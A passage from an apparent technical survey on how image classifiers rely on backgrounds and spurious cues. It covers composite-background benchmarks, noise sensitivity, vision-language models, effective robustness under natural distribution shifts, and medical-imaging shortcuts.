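Among the ImageNet models that Xiao and colleagues tested, accuracy on every variant rose with ImageNet accuracy, even on variants with no object. Better models therefore extract more class information from backgrounds. But accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose faster than accuracy on backgrounds alone, and the accuracy gap between the mixed variants tended to shrink.

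These two trends are compatible if the object and background contribute to a model's score in a roughly additive way, as Kirichenko and colleagues found. In a weak model, the object might add 2 points to the score for the correct class and a misleading background might subtract 3. In a stronger model, the object might add 6 and the background subtract 4. The stronger model recognizes the background better and still classifies the image correctly.

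A recent test on more models supports the second trend. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and measured the accuracy of 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, the assignment of one background to each object that lowered their accuracy most, and then tested the other half on that pairing in new photographs. For 14 classifiers in the second half, average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to lose more (rank correlation −0.80).

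The BG-gap has not kept falling in every newer model. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) list a gap of 6.0 points for a mid-sized DINOv2 model and 5.3 for a larger one. The mid-sized model is about 11 points more accurate than the pretrained ResNet-50 of 2020 on both mixed variants, but its gap is the same, so it benefits just as much from a matching scene.

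### Noise and missing parts

Instead of swapping the background, which changes its meaning, a test can keep the scene and add noise to it. In 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues introduced RIVAL10 in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. The dataset has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a hand-drawn mask for every object. They added random noise to the object alone or to the background alone, at seven strengths, and compared how much each hurt the models' performance.

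Let a_bg be the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average, so the score ranges from −1 to 1. A model with accuracies of 90% and 70% scores 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and one with 60% and 40% scores 0.2/1 = 0.2. The first model scores higher for the same 20-point difference because its average of 80% limits the difference to 40 points.

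Noise on the object did more harm on average than noise on the background, but for ships and birds background noise was often worse. Among ResNets, those trained to resist adversarial attacks scored lowest, and contrastive training also lowered the score. The score rose with noise strength in transformers but stayed mostly stable in ResNets.

A model may score low because it uses the scene as evidence or because the noise disrupts its calculations, as in feature contamination. *DECAF* (You, 2026) tries to separate such cases. The method takes two images that differ only in the background and reveals both gradually, starting from a state that contains no information. If the complete images receive different scores, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the complete images score about the same, any earlier difference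 counts as fragility.

A test of this method on 72 models, using ImageNet-9, compared cases with almost the same total response but different behaviour. The largest of the three components matched the behaviour in 96.4% of cases. The total response matched it in 35.0%, close to guessing among three options, as expected when the totals are nearly equal. A large reaction to a new background is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the background as a clue.

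In *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal*, Cadet, Aloufi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic segmentation model to remove either the object or the background from images, and fitted linear classifiers to the frozen representations. The table gives accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with every class weighted equally.

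| Encoder | Complete image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with labels | 93% | 89% | 75% |
| SwAV | 91% | 87% | 72% |
| VICReg | 92% | 88% | 73% |
| DINOv2 | 97% | 96% | 89% |
| MAE | 69% | 71% | 37% |

Training without labels did not in itself make an encoder more dependent on scenes, since SwAV and VICReg closely resemble the supervised network. DINOv2 did best on both objects and backgrounds, which fits the pattern Xiao and colleagues found. However, these are probe results, so they show that the encoders represent class information from Caltech-101 scenes, not that a classifier would use it. The hole's outline may also have helped, as it did in No-FG.

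### Vision-language models

The models in those older studies mostly assigned images to a fixed list of classes. CLIP and the related SigLIP match images to written descriptions, and multimodal chat models answer questions about a picture. Both kinds of model were trained on far more varied data than ImageNet, but backgrounds still affect them.

Conclusions from ImageNet-9 depend on which comparison one makes. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) introduces a vision-language encoder that trains without non-matching pairs, and compares it with two encoders, each trained with a different standard contrastive loss. Each of the three encoders had a linear classifier trained on the original photographs.

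| Training method | Drop from Original to Mixed-Same | Drop from Original to Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |

LeVLJEPA has the smallest drop under both changes, which the paper presents as greater robustness. The BG-gap, which accounts for the effects of pasting, slightly favours SigLIP. These differences are hardly large enough to rank the models, but gaps of 11 or 12 points are substantial for recent encoders.

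*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) uses 23,176 pictures of birds pasted onto scenes to compare changing the background type, such as from land to water, with changing to another scene of the same type. Changing the type moved the margin between the two classes 1.67 times as far for OpenAI's CLIP and 1.39 times as far for SigLIP. Much of the movement therefore occurs even when the new scene is of the same type. Still, moving birds from their usual type of background to the other type reduced accuracy in all 12 comparisons.

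Backgrounds can matter more when the task is to name an action. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on video frames in which a person from one video appears against the background of another. With 400 actions to choose from, CLIP named the person's action 4.3% of the time, the background's action 15.1% of the time, and neither about 80% of the time. Against weather-forecast backgrounds, it answered "presenting weather forecast" in 89% of cases. A single frame shows no movement, though, so the person may have provided little information about the action.

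Chat models have an advantage here because users can tell them what to ignore. *Automated Background Swapping* reports zero-shot worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 31.5% for CLIP and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model instructed to disregard the background. Qwen3-VL did much worse without that instruction. CLIP's average accuracy was only 60%, so it may also have had trouble with the categories "waterbird" and "landbird". On generated pictures of four dog breeds in unusual places, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 80% and 92%.

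Warnings help less with unfamiliar cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, and generated ten pictures for each. Many of the cues are prominent objects in the scene, so this is a broader test than a background swap. The reasoning model o3 correctly answered 50.0% of the questions about these pictures, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions. Guessing would give 40.7%. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 58.1%.

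Yang and colleagues started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where a cue lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Their benchmark therefore shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### When a wrong answer has another cause

In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi asked how many errors on new backgrounds are caused by the background. They used an image editor to place each of 1,650 objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 scenes. A standard CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. They then hid groups of image patches to find the regions that each wrong answer depended on.

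By this measure, the background caused 15.6% of the errors, up from 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The largest category, at 43.7%, was confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape. If the ImageNet share also holds for these 33 classes, errors caused by the background explain only about 5 points of the 24-point fall in accuracy. This estimate may be too low, because a new scene could change which of two apes the model picks even when its answer depends mostly on the animal. The image editor may also have altered the animal. A fall in accuracy on generated backgrounds therefore doesn't directly measure reliance on backgrounds.

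When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects, the background's share of the errors rose to 33.9%. The model may rely on the background when the object is hard to recognize, which would explain the increase.

### Faults in the cutting and pasting

Every composite depends on an outline, which can be inaccurate. Xiao and colleagues removed the worst outlines by hand from their test images but not from their training images. *Automated Background Swapping* tested outlines that were deliberately too tight or too loose. Training with loose outlines, which included some of the background, did little harm, but training with tight ones, which cut off parts of the bird, lowered accuracy sharply. Tight outlines also leave pieces of the bird in what should be only background.

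Image generators can also leave flaws in the images they edit. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) describes blurry transitions around the object, and *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) notes that generators can add unwanted objects to a complex scene. *Corner Cases* (2025) found that backgrounds still contained clues to an object's class after a network had painted over the object.

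Li tests for pasting damage most directly, by pasting each object back onto its own photograph so only the pasting differs. Li excludes a classifier if its number of correct answers out of 800 changes by more than eight. On the new photographs, 6 of the 20 classifiers failed this test, which shows that pasting alone can disturb a model. For the hardest pairing, the drop was still 6.2 points after blurring the objects' outlines and 6.8 points after shaving a pixel off them, so the edges don't explain it.

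No such check can make a truck on the sea look natural. Mixed-Same has a related weakness as a control. A fish moved to another underwater scene keeps roughly suitable light and surroundings, but loses them in a kitchen. Part of the BG-gap may therefore come from how implausible the pictures look, rather than from the class the background suggests. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 multimodal models on photographs of real objects in unexpected settings. Such photographs avoid pasting but can't keep the object identical across settings.

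Unusual combinations are not always the hardest, either. Li found that aeroplanes in front of buildings had the largest drop of any pair, although buildings appear in 37% of the source collection's aeroplane photographs. Compared with a plain grey background, buildings lowered the score for aeroplanes by 51 points, while clouds lowered it by only 4. No background lowered the score for dogs by more than about 2 points. Some scenes may make certain shapes harder to pick out.

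### Whether using the background is a mistake

The main objection to all these tests is that context is legitimate evidence. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common. A half-hidden object favours A by 4 to 1, the scene favours B by 9 to 1, and the two clues are independent once the class is known. In ordinary photographs the odds are then 9 to 4 for B, so B is right 69% of the time. If the background is random, the scene is no evidence of the class, and A is right 80% of the time. A classifier that answers B is giving the best answer for ordinary photographs, but will score lower on a random-background test for doing so.

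Xiao and colleagues accept that people also use context, and that context may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. But they think their models rely on backgrounds more than people do, since people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs. This is plausible, but settling it would require testing people on the same composites.

Tests with random backgrounds measure how much a model depends on the background, but they don't show whether that dependence is an error. With a gap of 6 points, a user could lose about that much accuracy if scenes stop matching objects. This may not matter for a camera that always watches the same lake. To show that a model overuses the background, researchers need to compare the model with the best possible classifier for the training data, as Hermann and colleagues did.

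The evidence is mixed on how much performance a model loses when it stops relying on context. When Yang and colleagues trained a small multimodal model on pictures with misleading cues, its score on unseen cues rose from 35% to 78%, but its general performance fell by 14%. They conclude that some of the model's ordinary success had depended on shortcuts. Training on a narrow set of generated pictures could also have caused some of the drop, as training on composites seems to have done for Xiao and colleagues.

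Aniraj and colleagues propose a model that uses the scene to find the object but not to classify it. One network takes the whole image and selects the relevant patches, and a second network receives only those. The background is removed before the second network starts because each patch would otherwise absorb information from its neighbours. With perfect outlines of the birds in Waterbirds, hiding the background at the start of the second network gave 97.2% accuracy on the worst group, while hiding it at the end gave 84.0%. On ImageNet-9, where the model has to find the object itself, the BG-gap was 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. Accuracy on the original photographs was 97.5%, compared with 98.1% for DINOv2.

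## Comparison with shifts that occur outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments so far, researchers made the nuisance or moved it from one picture to another. People who use a classifier also encounter changes that nobody designed, such as a new camera, a street in another country, or a drawing where the model expected a photograph. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a distribution shift natural when the test images are unmodified, and synthetic when someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Success on synthetic shifts is useful mainly if it predicts success on natural ones.

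### Separating robustness from accuracy

More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so a high score on shifted data does not by itself show robustness. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly better on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for model A.

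To judge such cases, the researchers needed to know how much accuracy a model would normally lose. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet in the standard way and plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted test set against its accuracy on the standard one. The points lay close to a straight line once both axes were on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The line gives a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

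ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model like A and 80% for a model like B. Model A's effective robustness is 75 − 70 = 5 points, and model B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, because it may lower accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given higher average accuracy on those frames.

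### Corruption scores and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Their natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's original one, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The synthetic shifts included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial attacks. When accuracy on ImageNetV2 was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the standard models fell almost exactly on a straight line, and most models trained for robustness stayed close to it.

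Across the models with non-standard training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so either one accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Robustness to a few individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor, but models trained on those corruptions did not improve much on the natural shifts.

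These correlations are low partly because there was little natural robustness to predict. The best of the highly accurate models beat the line by only one or two points, and when nearly all models have the same value, chance differences can hide a real relationship. ImageNetV2 is also unlikely to show the benefits of training on noise or blur, since it consists of ordinary photographs. Some of the accuracy lost on it may not reflect a change that matters to users. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis that attributes much of the loss to statistical bias in how the new images were selected. Correcting for that bias reduces the loss from between 11 and 14 points to 3.6.

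The study is therefore good evidence against using an average corruption score as a general measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence against using a particular corruption to predict a similar natural shift, a possibility that Taori and colleagues leave open.

Training on other data was the main exception to their negative result. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and models trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5. However, a network trained on 300 million images from another collection scored −0.2. Training on as little as 1/32 of the usual ImageNet images lowered accuracy on both test sets, but the models stayed on the same line. The number of images thus matters less than what they show, although the study does not identify which kinds of variety help.

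### Where synthetic training helped

Hendrycks and colleagues set out to challenge the claim that robustness to synthetic shifts does not carry over to natural ones. They collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects (ImageNet-R), and 1,000 photographs that were already blurry when uploaded. They also used Google StreetView pictures of shop fronts, for which they could vary the country, year or camera while keeping the other two fixed.

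Two of their training methods distort the training images heavily. AugMix combines simple operations, such as shifting an image and reducing the number of colour levels. DeepAugment passes the image through a network built to reproduce or sharpen pictures, with some of the network's weights and activations scrambled. The table gives the error rates of a ResNet-50.

| Test images | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
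|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| Naturally blurry photographs | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| Shop fronts, same conditions as in training | 27.2% | 26.6% | 30.5% | – |
| Shop fronts in France | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% | – |

The gain on renditions can't come from better recognition in general, because the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes was 7.9% with ordinary training and 8.0% with both methods. Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for the same combination. Both groups therefore accept this gain, and their main disagreement is about how typical it is.

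The blurry photographs are the most direct test of ImageNet-C, because they contain a natural version of one of its corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues compared nine versions of ResNet-50 and found almost the same ranking on real and simulated blur. Using both methods together cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur, from 65% to 45%, but by only 7 points on real blur. This comparison is rough, because the two tests use different photographs and numbers of classes, but it suggests that ImageNet-C is more useful for ranking models than for predicting how much accuracy a user will gain.

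On the shop fronts, a different year or an older camera raised the error by at most 1.4 points, while testing on French shops doubled it. None of the distortions used in training helped much with the French shops. These differ from North American shops in architecture and design, and distorting the texture of training images doesn't teach a network those differences. The distortions also did little for photographs of clothing in which the researchers varied the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. The models improved on these images only about as much as on ordinary ones.

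Training on synthetic distortions helped when they resembled the natural shift. Training with blur and texture changes helped models with blurry pictures and, to some extent, with drawings. By the same reasoning, a model that handles pasted backgrounds well might also handle unusual scenery, but that is no reason to expect it to do well in a new hospital or country.

### Copying a robust model

A network might become robust to natural shifts by copying the representation of a model that is already robust to them. Zhang and colleagues tried this before they developed their theory of feature contamination, in which neurons learn irrelevant features along with useful ones. They used six pretrained models as teachers, five of them CLIP networks. For each teacher, they trained a randomly initialized student with the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's representation of every training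 image. They then fitted a linear probe to each frozen representation, using ordinary labeled training images, and tested the probes on shifted data.

The researchers used eight shift datasets. Five were based on ImageNet, one contained wildlife camera images, and one contained tissue slides. The last was DomainNet, where the networks trained on photographs, paintings and clip art and then classified sketches. On the ImageNet-based sets, the students closed about half of the average gap in effective robustness between standard models and the teachers. They did worse on the wildlife images and DomainNet.

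The four convolutional CLIP networks give the fairest comparison because their students matched them almost exactly on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average accuracy over those four network-student pairs.

| Test set | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.2% | 63.0% |
| ObjectNet | 46.6% | 40.1% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified) | 32.6% | 19.1% |
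| ImageNet Sketch | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 62.4% | 46.6% |

In other cases, the students had not fully learned to copy their teachers. The student of a CLIP transformer scored 6 points below its teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the DomainNet student scored 9 points below its teacher on familiar kinds of image. Even on wildlife images from familiar locations, the student scored 32 out of 100 and the teacher 49. On the tissue slides, the student copied its teacher successfully, and the remaining gap on new data was small, with 89.8% accuracy for the student and 92.9% for the teacher.

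Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain why the students performed worse than the teacher. The teacher's representation might contain spurious features, but the student copies that representation, so those features should reduce both networks' performance about equally.

Despite this argument, the student can acquire shortcuts that its teacher lacks, because it learns to match the teacher only on the training images and can do so by using different properties of those images. Suppose one number in the teacher's representation is +1 when the image contains the shape of a fish and −1 when it doesn't, with both cases equally common. Suppose also that water is present in 95% of the images with a fish and absent from 95% of the others. A student could ignore the shape and output 0.9 when it detects water and −0.9 otherwise. This would remove 81% of the squared error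 it would have if it always output 0. But for a fish in a kitchen with no water visible, the student would output −0.9 where the teacher would output +1. The student would have learned a spurious correlation between water and the teacher's output, even if the teacher never used the water.

It is not known whether the real students learned such shortcuts. One way to find out would be to measure their BG-gap, the accuracy they lose when backgrounds stop matching the class.

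Zhang and colleagues show that a student can fail without any spurious correlation. In a simulation, they trained a small ReLU network to output the exact strengths of the core features, an ideal representation. As in their classification simulations, the ReLU network also learned the independent background features and had a high error when those features shifted, while a linear network did not. Feature contamination is therefore a possible cause of the gap between students and teachers, but the simulation does not show how much of the gap it explains for CLIP's students.

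### What CLIP had already seen

Another possible explanation is that CLIP had been trained on images like those in the shifted test sets. Its training data came from all over the web, whereas the students were trained only on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues dismissed this explanation because, in an earlier study, CLIP was still robust after being retrained without the images most similar to the test sets.

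Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on that earlier study, returned to the question in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They point out that deleting near-copies of the test images leaves other images in the same style, so a training set without a particular sketch of a lighthouse may still contain thousands of other sketches. To measure this, they labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 test-set images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort a web collection of 200 million images, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there.

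At least 7.9% of the web collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The supposedly cleaned training set from the earlier study still contained at least 6.4%, or about 12 million. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million images, all of them natural, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles comes from training on those styles.

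This fits part of the students' results. The students almost matched their teachers on ImageNetV2, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, but were 13 to 16 points behind on sketches and renditions. But they were also about 14 points behind on ImageNet-A and nearly 7 behind on ObjectNet, which both consist of photographs. A lack of drawings in the training data can't directly explain those gaps, but CLIP may also have seen a wider range of photographs, which could help explain them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied a public web collection, whereas the CLIP teachers trained on a private one that may have a different mix of styles.

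The test sets have a similar problem. In several of them, including ImageNet-R and DomainNet's paintings, at least 5% of the images meant to be unfamiliar are photographs, which makes the models look more robust than they are.

### Photographs sorted by background

Natural photographs can also test reliance on backgrounds, without the faults of cutting and pasting. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, introduced CounterAnimal, a collection of wildlife photographs covering 45 of ImageNet's animal classes. For each animal, they sorted the photographs by background and kept two groups, a "common" one on which CLIP does well and a "counter" one on which it does badly. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but about 71% of those on grass.

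All the CLIP models in the study lost accuracy on the counter groups, whatever their architecture and training data. Models trained on ImageNet lost less. This reverses the usual ranking on the ImageNet-based shifts, where CLIP models are more robust.

How the researchers chose the backgrounds explains at least part of the reversal. They selected the pairs of groups on which a CLIP model showed a large drop, so CLIP was bound to look vulnerable. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while more accurate models gained at least 8 points there for every extra point on ImageNet. A test built from one model's mistakes helps find that model's weaknesses, but it distorts comparisons with other models.

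CounterAnimal is also less controlled than composites. A polar bear on grass may be in a zoo, and it may be closer to the camera or dirtier than one on snow. The 27-point drop therefore includes the effects of anything else that differs between the two groups, as well as the effect of the background. A model that fails on both CounterAnimal and the ImageNet-9 composites very probably relies on backgrounds.

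### X-rays from new hospitals

Medicine provides some of the clearest cases of shortcuts that nobody planted. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a pneumonia-detection model that relied on marks identifying the hospital, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied a similar failure in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Early in the pandemic, many researchers built training sets by combining X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another, so any visible difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen infected patient higher than a randomly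 chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The networks' AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from other hospitals.

The researchers used several methods to see what the networks relied on. Besides the lungs, the networks responded to the text markers that show left and right, the edges of the image, and the position of the patient's shoulders. An ordinary test set could not reveal the problem because it came from the same sources and contained the same shortcuts.

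The networks behave like a classifier trained on Waterbirds, but the cause would be harder to fix. A researcher could cover the text markers and still leave the edges and shoulders as clues. Some of the drop in AUC may also have come from differences in patients and equipment between hospitals rather than from shortcuts.

### When a shift leaves the shortcut useful

A natural shift reveals a shortcut only if it makes the shortcut unreliable. The table compares two hypothetical models at two new locations. One uses only the animal and is right 85% of the time everywhere, and the other uses only the background and is right whenever the background matches the class.

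| Test data | Background matches the class | Model using the animal | Model using the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Mildly different location | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Very different location | 60% | 85% | 60% |

The model that relies on the shortcut is still more accurate at the mildly different location, and the ranking reverses only at the third location. A researcher who tested only the mild shift would find that higher accuracy on ordinary data goes with higher accuracy after the shift, and might conclude that shortcuts are harmless.

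Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks are poor tests of methods for removing spurious correlations. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a spurious feature, and show that the usual straight-line relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy breaks down when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed the straight line. The use of such benchmarks may explain why ordinary training so often does as well as the specialised methods.

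A straight line is not conclusive evidence against a benchmark, because it could also appear if all the models relied on a shortcut to a similar degree. The shift would then harm them all without separating them. Still, ImageNetV2 produced a nearly perfect line in the results of Taori and colleagues, so it probably tests reliance on shortcuts very little. A method that works on Waterbirds could fail to help on ImageNetV2 because ImageNetV2 doesn't contain the problem the method solves.

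### What constructed benchmarks make easier

Constructed datasets, by contrast, usually contain a severe shortcut but give researchers help they would not have with natural data. The 2026 reproducibility study removed some of that help. It compared five ways of correcting a biased classifier on synthetic and real images, with few training examples and a very strong spurious correlation. Two of the methods were group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss, and last-layer retraining. The other three use tools for explaining a model's decisions.

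The explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent. It alters training images so that the classifier's prediction changes, then adds the altered images to the training set to break the correlation. CFKD was also the only one of the five methods that did not need group labels, which record both an image's class and whether the nuisance is present.

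On Waterbirds, group labels require no extra work because Sagawa and colleagues pasted in the backgrounds themselves. For natural images, somebody has to notice the nuisance and label it. The reproducibility study tried to automate this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap of the regions in each image that influenced the classifier and groups similar heatmaps. If one cluster highlights a watermark and another highlights faces, a person can label whole clusters at once. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare.

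Even this more realistic study dealt with only one nuisance at a time and treated it as either present or absent, while the X-rays had at least three nuisances. Two classes and five binary nuisances would form 64 groups. A training set the size of Waterbirds would then average 75 images per group, and the rarest combinations might have none.

Many constructed benchmarks also keep the nuisance neatly apart from the signal. A pasted forest and a pasted bird occupy different pixels, and the nuisance in a simulation often has its own coordinates. One of the methods in the study, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), relies on a similar separation inside the network. It estimates a direction v of length 1 along which the representation changes when the nuisance is present, then replaces each representation a with

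a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z),

where z is the average representation of images without the nuisance. Every image then has the same value along v, so later layers can't use that direction to detect the nuisance. If the signal varies at right angles to v, it survives intact. If it varies at 45 degrees to v, the correction also removes half of the signal's variance. The study warns that the required separation may not hold in practice, especially with small datasets. Feature contamination could also mix features that were separate in the input.

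The strength of the correlation also matters. Exceptions in just 1% of the images were enough to help Kirichenko and colleagues' networks learn the signal. Natural data usually contain some exceptions, so an experiment without any can exaggerate how much a network loses when it trains on natural data. Such an experiment may also favour methods that generate new examples over those that make better use of rare ones. Natural datasets often contain several shortcuts of different and unknown strengths, so a ranking of methods at 100% correlation, or even at 95%, may not apply to them.

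Finally, Waterbirds makes tuning easier. Most correction methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training, that researchers choose by testing on a validation set. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so it's easy to spot a setting that fails on mismatched birds. In the reproducibility study, the spurious correlation was present in the validation set too, which left very few exceptions to test on and made the choice of settings unreliable.

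For example, suppose a validation set of 200 images contains four exceptions. In the long run, one setting would classify 80% of exceptions correctly and another only 60%. If their errors are independent, the worse setting has about a 40% chance of scoring at least as well as the better one on those four. With 100 exceptions, the chance falls to about 0.1%, but to collect that many, the researchers would first have to know which nuisance to look for.
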